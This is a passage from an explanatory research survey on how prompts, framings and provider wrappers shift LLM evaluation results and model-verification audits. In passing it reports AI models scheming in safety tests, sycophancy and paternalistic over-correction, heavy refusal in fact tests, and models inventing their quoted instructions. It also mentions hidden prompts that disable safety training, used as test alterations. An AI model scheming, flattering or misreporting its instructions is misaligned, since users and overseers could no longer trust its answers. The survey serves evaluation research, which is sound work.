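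Some of the changes matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing an AI system from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three framings.

| | Country tests significant, of 60 | Outcomes that changed rank | Median shift in utility ratio |
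|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 44% | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 60% | 2.15× |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 70% | 2.33× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 60% | 2.49× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 70% | 3.68× |

The last column is Trhlik and colleagues' measure of exchange rates. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one utility by the other in each of the five framings, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The average of the five medians is 2.47.

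That number compares the two most extreme of five framings, whereas the typical shift between any two is 1.55-fold. Sampling error alone would push that typical shift above 1. The researchers also set the utility of "no change" to zero, so any outcome with a utility close to zero produces very large ratios. For the top 5% of outcome pairs, the shift averages at least 38-fold, which mostly reflects division by small numbers rather than changes in values.

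In another respect the figure may be too low, because it compares utilities, not quantities. The utility of saving a life relative to that of receiving a large sum of money shifted 1.89-fold at the median, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that the price of a life can nearly double. That conclusion holds only if utility rises in proportion to money. If utility instead rises logarithmically from zero at $1, a life with half the utility of $1 million is worth $1,000, and doubling its utility makes it worth $1 million.

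Letting the models write before choosing also affected the results. Mazeika and colleagues had allowed only a one-letter answer. When Trhlik and colleagues had Qwen choose without reasoning, its median exchange-rate shift fell from 2.33-fold to 1.36-fold. In the tests on countries, removing reasoning increased the number of Llama-3.3-70B's 60 tests in which framing made a significant difference from 22 to 41, partly because the model's answers depended less on the order of the options. The framing effect therefore occurs without reasoning, but reasoning accounts for much of the headline exchange-rate figure.

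### One value system or a family of stances

Both readings can be written in the same notation. If o is an outcome and f a framing, the measured utility is

μ(o, f) = μ(o) + δ(o, f)

where μ(o) is a general value and δ(o, f) an adjustment for the task. Random noise can't explain δ, because the shifts repeat from sample to sample and several go the same way in all five models. The disagreement is about how large δ is, and whether it belongs to the model's values at all.

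Someone who believes that a model has a single value system can point out that δ is tiny compared with the distance between curing Alzheimer's disease and nuclear war. They can also object that framing a question changes what is being asked. A model writing a Reddit post has to produce a plausible one, so it may choose what a Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter with firm opinions would express different preferences for different clients. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects.

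The other reading starts from the fact that every question has a framing. The neutral version produced formal prose with more hedging than any other version, and its utility rankings differed from the rest more than those of any framing except Reddit. Treating the neutral version as the true μ(o) is the evaluator's choice. People also use models for tasks, so readers see the choices a model makes in a news article, whatever it would have picked in a survey.

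The correlation of 0.96 doesn't show that preferences are stable across framings, because a model can reach much of that agreement by ranking a cure for Alzheimer's above a $1 debt and the debt above a nuclear war. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues measured doesn't show it either, because a model can be consistent within each framing and still differ between them. The evidence supports a stable order for outcomes that are far apart. For the close comparisons that make headlines, such as lives in one country against lives in another, δ can be as large as the gap between the outcomes, so a rate measured in one framing shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

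According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that preferences shifted substantially with who asked and how, though in a single narrow scenario. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) raised the intensity of pressures such as economic hardship or a position in a hierarchy in steps from 0 to 1 and found that value scores changed nonlinearly, so testing a model only at 0 and 1 doesn't show how it behaves in between. *Framing Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to reduce framing effects and concludes that instructions, step-by-step reasoning and adjustments to activations have each worked only partly or only in particular settings.

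### Sycophancy under different prompts

Instructing a model to be accurate can make it less sycophantic without making it better overall. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a baseline system prompt and with one that told them to prioritise accuracy. The accuracy prompt lowered sycophancy in all eight, by more than sampling error could explain. But all eight also made the opposite error more often, being paternalistic towards users whose feelings or choices deserved validation. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed this. On a smaller set of scenarios, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these paternalistic errors in two of four assistants.

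The user's message also affects measured sycophancy. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested five models with prompts that cited authorities in support of a claim. Moving the claim from before the question to after it raised sycophancy in all five, although the text was otherwise identical. Citing several authorities instead of one raised the rate for Llama-3.0-8B, the most resistant model, from 34–46% to 61–62%.

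Longer conversations have a similar effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted only questions that a model answered correctly even when the researchers swapped the answer options, to avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy. All three models were sycophantic more often over several rounds than in a single one.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that most benchmarks choose their own number of turns and form of pushback and don't vary them. It cites a study by Laban and colleagues in which asking "are you sure?" made ten models change an average of 46% of their classifications. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model very different scores, each correct for its own template.

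*SyPS* (2026) proposes a score for this sensitivity. It presents each situation in K versions, labels each answer s as 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if not, and averages the difference over all pairs of versions:

SPSS = Σ |sₐ − s_b| / (K(K − 1)/2)

If one of four versions draws a sycophantic answer, three of the six pairs differ and the score is 0.5. If all four do, the score is 0, the same as for a model that is never sycophantic, so the score means little without the base rate of sycophantic answers. At temperatures above zero, the score also reflects sampling noise. A model that gives a sycophantic answer half the time, whatever the wording, has an expected score of 0.5. Repeating each version several times would show how much of the score is noise.

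### Refusals and repeated sampling

Repeated sampling produces much smaller changes in refusal than system prompts can. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama-3.1-8B with the verdict from five samples of the same request. The two agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the single answer is one of the five. For example, if the verdict is the majority answer and the model refuses a request half the time, one of the five samples will match the verdict 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a fresh sample.

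Greedy decoding on a server adds the numerical noise described earlier. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next, but the refusal verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and changes towards and away from refusal nearly cancelled out. Noise of this size is too small to explain the changes of tens of percentage points that Weidener and colleagues produced with system prompts.

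*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found unsafe responses in about 5.5% of cases at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures, and argues that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates the risk. One answer to each of many prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate, but evaluators need to sample the same prompt many times to find the rare failures a user could reach by regenerating the answer. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, three samples have only a 6% chance of revealing a failure, while 100 samples have an 87% chance.

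### When the order of models changes

A wrapper that shifts every model equally doesn't change their ranking. Several results above come close to this. Accuracy prompts lowered sycophancy in all eight models, and when *FIGS* reran three assistants, their rates moved by 3 to 5 points but their order stayed the same. Weidener and colleagues found the same ranking of providers under every framing.

The models' order changed more readily in an exploratory experiment by Trhlik and colleagues. They had nine models write a total of 22,500 texts on 100 topics in the five framings, and used classifiers to score each text for six emotions and five personality traits. They measured how closely the model rankings agreed across framings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.66, and ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. For ten of the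 eleven emotions and traits, the model that ranked first depended on the framing. The interaction between model and wrapper accounted for about 20% of the variation in the average scores.

These reversals are real but small. The median score differed from that of a reference text by 0.3 percentage points, and the largest difference was 8 points. The nine models are so close together that almost any change will reorder them. A leaderboard of "most agreeable" models would still show the new order, even though it means little.

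Large gaps can also come from testing models under unequal conditions. In the cited-authority tests, the untuned version of Llama-3.1 was more sycophantic when the prompt cited several authorities than any of the five models was when it cited one. If one laboratory had used several authorities and another had used one, the comparison would have reflected the difference between the prompts rather than between the models. Large shifts can also occur when every model has the same wrapper, as Gringras's sycophancy results showed.

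### The 2025 joint evaluation

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and these tests involved many of the same problems. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, and both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models, so the results don't describe the products customers were using.

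OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because it had different access to its own models and knew them far better. Some mismatches were in the wrapper. OpenAI left out its tests of developer messages because it and Anthropic structure system and developer messages differently. In one published example, the system message didn't quite fit the way Claude models mark turns in a conversation.

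The test conversations were uneven too. To test conflicts between system and user messages, OpenAI took prompts that human testers had found to work against particular models and replayed them unchanged to the others. Both Claude models did better than o3. OpenAI had expected this, since the prompts targeted its own models. A set developed against Claude might have produced a different ranking.

Changing one setting could also change how a model compared with others. OpenAI ran the Claude models with reasoning on by default, but in one scenario designed to bypass safety training, they did better with it off. Opus 4 also did worse with reasoning on in tests of *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, whereas Sonnet 4 was one of the two best models in those tests. In another scenario, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for the automatic grader's errors.

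In the tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The OpenAI reasoning models refused less often but made up facts more often. The tests restricted tools such as web browsing, and a model that declines to guess without a browser might look up the answer when it has one. The 70% rate is therefore for Claude without tools and can't be assumed to hold for a product that searches the web. OpenAI warned against taking the results as "directly representative of real-world misbehavior".

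The two companies later negotiated another round of mutual testing, but the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). Anthropic has since begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as it announced in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It wants outsiders to understand its systems about as well as it does.

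## Why statistical tests mistake a wrapper for a different model

Two tests are now standard baselines for checking whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. Both can detect small differences from a modest number of answers, but neither can show whether a difference comes from the weights or the wrapper.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the audit as a two-sample test. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and to the endpoint and collects several answers to each. The null hypothesis is that both sources, each a pair of model and wrapper, give every answer y to every prompt x with the same probability:

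p(y | x; m₁, w₁) = p(y | x; m₂, w₂)

Since almost every long answer is unique, counting identical answers doesn't work for free text. Gao and colleagues therefore use *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which works with the similarity between answers. A function called a *kernel*, k, scores how alike two answers are. If y and y′ are independent answers from the first source and z and z′ are independent answers from the second, then

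MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

where E means the average over many draws. The formula adds the average similarity within each source and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the sources have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

The simplest kernel equals 1 when two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose a reference model, asked to name a colour in one word, answers "blue" with probability 0.70, "teal" with 0.20 and "red" with 0.10. An endpoint gives the same answers with probabilities 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.54. Two from the endpoint match with probability 0.42, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.41. MMD² is therefore 0.54 + 0.42 − 0.82, or 0.14. With this kernel, MMD² always equals the sum of the squared differences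 in probability, here 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.30².

For longer text, Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel based on the *Hamming distance*. This kernel lines up two answers from the start, pads the shorter one and counts the positions with the same character or token. "Teal" and "red" score 1 because they share an "e" in second place, while "blue" and "teal" score 0. Because the kernel gives credit for partial matches, it needs far fewer samples. In one comparison with ten answers per prompt, it detected a 4-bit copy of a model in 93% of trials, while the exact-match kernel detected it in 5%, no better than chance.

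The Hamming kernel is also very sensitive to layout. If an endpoint puts a space before "teal", every letter moves one place along and none matches the original. This is why a dropped space made one Mistral endpoint fail every trial when Zhu and colleagues checked it. A system prompt that makes a model open with "Sure!" could similarly shift everything that follows.

The Hamming kernel also misses some differences between models, because MMD computed with it depends only on how often each character appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "is" or "at" with equal probability, and another answers "it" or "as" with equal probability. They never give the same answer, but both start with "i" or "a" equally often and end with "s" or "t" equally often, so the MMD is zero.

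Estimates of MMD are noisy, so the auditor needs to know how large a distance could arise by chance. A *permutation test* pools both sources' answers to each prompt, shuffles them, splits them into two new groups and recalculates the distance, typically hundreds of times. If both sources have the same distribution, the original split is one of many equally likely ones. The p-value is the share of shuffled splits with a distance at least as large as the original split's.

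Suppose the reference answers "blue" three times and the endpoint answers "red" three times. There are 20 ways to split the six answers into two labelled groups of three. Two of them separate the colours completely, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four answers each, the p-value is 2/70, or 0.03, and the test rejects equality at the 5% level.

### Model Equality Testing and the Llama endpoints

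Gao and colleagues first tried the test on altered copies of five open-weight models. Some copies were quantized, and others carried a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that providers can add to text to recognise it later. They asked for continuations of 25 Wikipedia passages, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens per answer. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. It also detected most complete model swaps in every trial, but it was less reliable within the Llama family, where, for example, it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B in about 75% of trials.

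They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. To allow for ordinary differences in precision, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from the published weights at both full and half precision. They flagged 11:

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
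| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Replicate | 2 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Passing the test didn't prove that a provider served unaltered weights. All four of Together's endpoints passed, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. (The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together.) Under the audit's cautious rule, the test detected an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B in at most 7% of trials.

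Failing the test didn't prove that the weights were different either. The paper's subtitle is about which model an API is serving, but the test only checks whether the API's outputs differ from the reference's. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B endpoint was about as far from the reference as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its published samples look less varied than the reference's: three continuations about the same book all gave the same publisher and year, while those from the reference disagreed. A lower temperature would reduce variety in this way. But Perplexity's Llama-3.1 8B endpoint also solved only 6% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 67% for the full-precision reference, and temperature is unlikely to explain so large a drop. A hidden prompt, damaged weights or a software fault might explain it, but the distance alone can't show which.

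Gao and colleagues tried to match the providers' wrappers. They requested temperature 1 from every provider and checked that their token count for each prompt matched the one the provider reported. For the Llama-3.1 models the counts differed, because the standard chat template inserted the current date and the providers' templates apparently didn't. The researchers switched to the older Llama-3 template, which gave matching counts. Without this check, they would have compared prompts that included a date with prompts that didn't.

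A mismatch in temperature is easier to detect than some changes to the weights. When the researchers sampled one set of outputs at temperature 1 and the other at 0.5 or 1.5, the test detected the difference in 97% to 100% of trials for each of three models. It detected 8-bit copies of the same models in 79%, 30% and 8% of trials. The last figure is barely above the 5% expected when nothing has changed.

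### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu and colleagues designed their test for auditors who can run the claimed model themselves. For each of 100 prompts, the auditor collects one answer from the endpoint and 100 from their own reference copy of the model. If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the endpoint's answer is equally likely to take any rank when the auditor orders it with the reference answers.

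To order them, the test needs a score for each answer. The reference model reads the answer and, at every step, ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer whose three tokens ranked first, first and fourth would score (ln 1 + ln 1 + ln 4)/3, or 0.46. Predictable answers score near zero and surprising ones score higher. If m is the number of reference answers, the endpoint's position for one prompt is

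r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / m

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Under the null hypothesis, the values of r should spread evenly from 0 to 1. The *Cramér–von Mises* statistic measures how far they depart from an even spread over n prompts. With the values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

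With four prompts, evenly spaced values of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give a test statistic of 0.02. Values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.62, well above the 5% threshold of about 0.44. A customer-service prompt could easily produce values like these, because the reference model scores the answers without that prompt and so assigns a low probability to an opening such as "Thank you for contacting us". Lowering the endpoint's temperature pushes the values towards 0 instead, because the answers contain more top-ranked tokens.

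The test ignores some superficial differences that mislead the Hamming kernel, such as the dropped space. But it still detects changes in prompts, and Zhu and colleagues meant it to. Their alternative hypothesis covers "any observable deviation", and they list prompt injection among the examples. They measured power while a simulated provider sent anywhere from none to all of its requests to an altered version, and averaged the results over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1:

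| Alteration | Rank test | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden prompt that disables safety training | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.39–0.64 | 0.21–0.63 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |

Both tests detected the hidden prompts more reliably than altered weights, even though the prompts left the weights unchanged. These prompts are extreme, since they tell the model to take on a new character with no rules. But the tests give the same result for a harmful prompt, a harmless one and a different model. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes another way to verify what a provider runs, notes that both tests check whether outputs are statistically consistent with a reference model's distribution.

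### When a role prompt matters more than the model

The endpoint in the colour example runs the reference model's own weights, and its answers differ only because of a role prompt. A second model, queried without a prompt, is much closer to the reference:

| | Blue | Teal | Red | Squared distance from model A, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, bare | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model A, role prompt | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
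| Model B, bare | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

Changing the prompt produces a squared distance 28 times as large as changing the model does. An auditor who picked whichever endpoint was closer to the reference would accept the wrong model and accuse the provider that was serving the right one.

The earlier inequality for total variation distance, known as the triangle inequality, shows how little the auditor can conclude from a distance alone. It also holds for MMD without the square, which is how Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, define it, but not for the squared version in the table. The unsquared distances are 0.37 for the role prompt and 0.07 for model B. With the wrapper effect measured on the reference model and the model effect measured in the endpoint's wrapper, as before, it gives a lower limit as well as an upper one:

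|wrapper effect − model effect| ≤ observed distance ≤ wrapper effect + model effect

Suppose an auditor observes a distance of 0.37 and knows that a hidden prompt could move the reference model's answers by up to 0.37. The inequality then allows any model effect from 0 to about 0.75, so the auditor can't rule out that the models are identical or that they differ by about twice the observed distance.

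The left side of the inequality also allows a real difference to disappear. If a reseller serves model B with an instruction to prefer common colour names, and this moves 0.05 of probability from "teal" to "blue", the answers have exactly the same probabilities as model A's. The test then rejects equality only 5% of the time, however many answers the auditor collects. Matching a model's answers is easy for one question but would be much harder across 25 long prompts. An ordinary system prompt is therefore more likely to shrink a difference between models than to erase it, but a smaller difference still lowers the power of the test.

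### Same weights, different system messages

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how often harmless prompts cause false positives. They took five small open-weight models and compared each model with itself. One side had no system message. The other had a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant." or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. The weights, sampling settings and chat template stayed the same, so every rejection was a false positive. The table gives the number of models that each test rejected, out of five:

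| | Single space | "Helpful assistant" | Customer service | Total of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The rank test made more errors as the prompt grew longer, and it rejected every model under the customer-service prompt. Model Equality Testing wrongly rejected three models, two Qwen and one Gemma, even when the system message was a single space. It also rejected them under both other prompts, but it never rejected Hammer2.1-1.5B. Its results therefore depended more on the model than on the length of the prompt.

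A system prompt containing only a space usually changes the model's input by more than one character, because a system message brings its own special tokens to mark where it starts and ends. Some templates, such as Dream-7B's, also insert a default system prompt when the user doesn't supply one, so sending a space replaces a whole sentence. This may explain some of the rejections, though the experiment wasn't designed to find out.

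The system messages caused most of the false positives, and poor calibration of the tests is an unlikely explanation. As a control, Wang and colleagues compared each of 36 models, including these five, with itself, using the same system message. Model Equality Testing rejected none of them and the rank test rejected two, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce.

Five models are too few for precise rates. The 15 comparisons aren't independent, because each model appears three times, so 10 against 8 is no evidence that one test is better than the other. The models are also small, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. A second experiment added two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and used two other prompts, a safety policy and instructions for a tool-using agent. Under each prompt, Model Equality Testing rejected four of six models and the rank test rejected all six.

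The same problem occurs with commercial models. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran Model Equality Testing on two flagship models (GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and three cheaper ones (Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-4.1-mini and GLM-4.7). They tried six wrappers that varied the role prompt, temperature and retrieved text, such as a medical-triage role at temperature 0.1 with retrieval. The test rejected the genuine model in 29 of 30 trials. With an unchanged wrapper, it had rejected only one of 16 models.

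Even the simplest of the six wrappers, which had no role prompt and no retrieval, caused false positives for four of the five models. It used a temperature of 0, while Model Equality Testing normally samples its reference answers at a temperature of 1. This mismatch is the likely cause, which would fit the original paper's finding that the test detects temperature differences almost perfectly.

Both studies promote a competing test. Wang and colleagues compare which software tools a model chooses, and Fang and colleagues compare its answers to obscure factual questions. Both teams therefore had an incentive to find conditions in which the older tests fail, but they used the published software for Model Equality Testing, and role prompts and low temperatures are common in commercial services.

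Across the same six wrappers, Model Equality Testing also detected all 60 real substitutions, but it rejected 89 of the 90 endpoints tested, including 29 of the 30 that had not swapped models. Under these conditions, a rejection is almost no evidence of a swap. Suppose one relay in ten swaps models. If the wrappers vary like these, a rejection raises the probability that a relay has swapped from 10% to 10.3%. If the wrappers match, the false positive rate is one in 16, and the test catches every swap, a rejection raises the probability to 64%.

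### Why more samples make it worse

Auditors normally collect more data to get a more reliable answer, and this helps them detect altered weights. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of answers per prompt from 10 to 50, their test's power to detect an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B rose from 30% to 96%. The test still flagged an identical copy as different only 7% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

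Larger samples also make tests better at detecting wrappers. In the colour example, the estimate of MMD² varies by chance even when the two distributions are equal. With n answers from each side, its standard deviation is then about 1/n, or about 0.05 with 20 answers, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. The true distance stays the same, so the role prompt's 0.14 can be distinguished from chance variation after a few dozen answers, and model B's 0.005 after several hundred. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for the rank test, in which the number of prompts needed for a given power is inversely proportional to the squared distance from an even spread. If a wrapper produces half the squared distance, the auditor needs twice as many prompts to detect it.

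With enough data, a test sensitive to a wrapper's effect will detect it, however small. Liu and Gandy describe this as a general problem with testing for exact equality. Real distributions are almost never exactly equal, so a large enough sample will lead to rejection. They also warn that failing to reject doesn't show that two distributions are equal, because the sample may have been too small.

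The test is still right that the two output distributions differ. As before, the mistake is to conclude that the weights do.

A stricter significance level only increases the number of answers it takes for this error to appear. With 100 answers from each side, an ordinary chi-squared test would reject the role-prompted model more than 99% of the time at the 5% level and about 90% of the time at the 0.1% level.

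Taking fewer samples doesn't solve the problem either, because no sample size would let the test usually detect a swap to model B and usually accept model A with its role prompt. With the same 100 answers and the 5% level, the test would detect the swap only about 11% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 1,300 answers from each side, but about 40 are enough to reject model A with its role prompt that often.

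## Wrappers and settings that evaluators cannot see or set

An auditor who could copy an endpoint's wrapper exactly would avoid most of these false positives. But providers can add text that customers never see, and the largest developers have removed or restricted sampling controls on many of their models.

### Counting tokens that the customer did not send

Providers usually charge by the token for what the model reads, including any text they add themselves. An auditor can therefore count the tokens in a message, including the markers from the official chat template, and subtract that total from the number of input tokens billed. A surplus suggests that the model read something the auditor didn't send.

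Sending messages of different lengths helps to show why a provider bills for more tokens than the evaluator counts. Suppose the provider bills 37 tokens for a 12-token message and 237 for a 212-token message. The surplus is 25 both times, so the provider probably puts the same 25 tokens in front of every message. If the bills were 15 and 265 instead, the surplus would grow with the message, which would suggest a different *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, and so perhaps a different model.

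Wang and colleagues ran this check on 75 endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter, all for open-weight chat models whose official token counts they could compute themselves. On ordinary messages, 44% of the endpoints deviated from the official template.

Far fewer endpoints showed signs of a hidden prompt. The 44% includes endpoints that billed too few tokens and endpoints whose count varied from call to call. Only nine had a constant surplus, and for five of them it was a single token, which is more likely to come from the template than from an instruction. The other four had surpluses of 6, 7, 12 and 25 tokens.

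Even the surplus of 25 tokens on a Llama-3.2-3B endpoint may only mean that the provider followed Meta's official template. As with Llama 3.1, that template inserts a short block with the date and the model's knowledge cutoff, which comes to about 25 tokens with its markers. Wang and colleagues left such blocks out of their own count because providers may legitimately omit them.

Wang and colleagues also compared nine OpenRouter endpoints with local copies of the claimed models. Five had a surplus, though for three of them it was one token. The table gives the number of endpoints that each test rejected:

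| | Surplus (5 endpoints) | No surplus (4 endpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 5 | 3 |
| Rank-based uniformity test | 4 | 3 |
| Wang and colleagues' test of tool choices | 1 | 1 |

They suggest that hidden prompts misled the two text-based tests. But those tests also rejected three of the four endpoints that had no surplus, so hidden prompts can't explain all the rejections unless some of the prompts weren't billed. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running, so the comparison can't show which test was right.

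### A larger audit with bills and answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) combined bills with a separate check of the model's identity. In October 2026, Parikh requested one-word answers to questions such as "Name a poet" from 96 OpenRouter endpoints for 13 open models, then matched the answers to profiles of 94 models. This method picks the right model 92.5% of the time from 40 answers. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they claimed to serve.

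Parikh compared each endpoint's billed token counts with those of other providers of the same model, which should all use the same tokenizer. Of the 95 endpoints with such peers, 19 billed more tokens than their peers for the same message. Fifteen of the 19 still matched the claimed model, including three Llama 3.3 70B endpoints that billed 25 extra tokens, which may again be Meta's date block.

All four mismatched endpoints were also among the 19. If surpluses had nothing to do with mismatches, that would happen about once in 800 times. Four days later, Parikh sent the four endpoints three kinds of message and recorded how many more tokens they billed than their peers:

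| Claimed model | Short question | Same question with Parikh's system prompt | Longer message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79 | 79 | 79 |

The Kimi surplus almost disappeared when Parikh sent a system prompt, so the provider probably uses a default prompt that the customer's prompt replaces. Without that default prompt, the answers still looked like those of an older model, Kimi K2, so the prompt didn't cause the mismatch. A reasoning setting is the likelier cause, because this endpoint answered without reasoning, and when Parikh turned reasoning off at other Kimi K2.5 endpoints, the three that gave usable answers also looked like Kimi K2.

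The Llama surplus came from a different model. On three further messages, the endpoint billed 20, 43 and 24 tokens, the same counts as providers of Google's Gemma 4 31B. The genuine Llama 4 Maverick used 15, 40 and 21 tokens. Two of the endpoint's three replies also identified the model as Gemma 4. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts, and by 20 October OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. A small, nearly constant surplus can therefore come from another model's tokenizer and template, without any added text.

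Parikh could not resolve the other two cases. The Mistral endpoint belongs to the model's own developer, which may be serving either a newer release under the old name or the claimed model with a fixed 12-token prefix. Either explanation would be consistent with the bills and the answers.

### Models that are never bare

Some models come with a large surplus even when the customer sends no system prompt. Parikh asked models "What is today's date?" and recorded the input tokens on the bill:

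| Model | Input tokens billed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90–93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

Grok 4.7 used 1,235 more input tokens than GPT-4o on every message, and a one-line question came to 1,247 tokens. Differences between tokenizers are too small to explain this. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache, which reuses earlier processing of identical text, so at least that many tokens were the same in every call.

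Even when an evaluator sends no system prompt, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 both receive other text before the question, about 200 tokens for one model and more than 1,200 for the other. An evaluator comparing them may not realize this text is there. Parikh sent all requests through OpenRouter, so it is not certain that xAI, which makes Grok, added the text.

### What a bill cannot show

The billed token count is only a lower bound on the amount of added text. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date in both of Parikh's attempts, which a model can do reliably only if something supplies the date. Yet the billed count was 11 tokens, the same as for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, which did not give the correct date. The date must have reached the older models as unbilled text or through some other channel.

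The surplus is also a net figure. If a provider drops a 25-token block from the official template and adds a 25-token instruction, the billed token count stays the same. Comparing counts across model versions can also mislead, because the tokenizer may have changed. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may use up to about 35% more tokens for the same text, so the count can rise even when no text has been added.

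Auditors also can't tell from a token count what the added text is. Seventy-nine tokens could be a safety policy, a style guide or an instruction to promote a product. Auditors can ask the model to quote its instructions, but models often make such text up. When asked to do this, the mismatched DeepSeek endpoint produced the line "You are a large language model, trained by Google" in its reasoning but named DeepSeek in its replies.

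Some hidden settings, such as whether a model reasons before answering, add no input tokens. Of the 15 DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoints in Parikh's audit, 11 reasoned before nearly every answer, three never did, and one did on 38% of calls. The choice of provider can also be hidden. When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the provider for ten Llama 4 Maverick requests, four came back with Gemma 4's token counts. An evaluator who doesn't fix the provider may therefore be averaging over two models.

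### Sampling settings that no longer work

Evaluators have often run API models at temperature 0, but many recent models no longer allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and to Claude Opus 4.7 or later fail with an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default.

According to OpenRouter, the settings for Opus 4.7 are instead "silently ignored" on its service, and the request succeeds. Both statements can be true if OpenRouter removes the settings before forwarding the request. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also lists the settings as ignored for Sonnet 5.

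A researcher who requests temperature 0 for Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter gets answers at the default temperature, with no error to warn them, and may publish the results as greedy decoding. If the answers vary, the researcher may blame rounding errors on the server when the cause is ordinary sampling.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from a request unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many providers' models, reports that OpenAI rejects GPT-6 Astra requests that include a temperature. For the first three models, evaluators can choose the temperature or let the model reason, but not both.

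The same rule removes log probabilities, the token-level figures that show how close a model came to a different answer. The rank-based uniformity test needs them from its reference model. The method used to track 189 endpoints hourly also relies on them, so it can't track these models.

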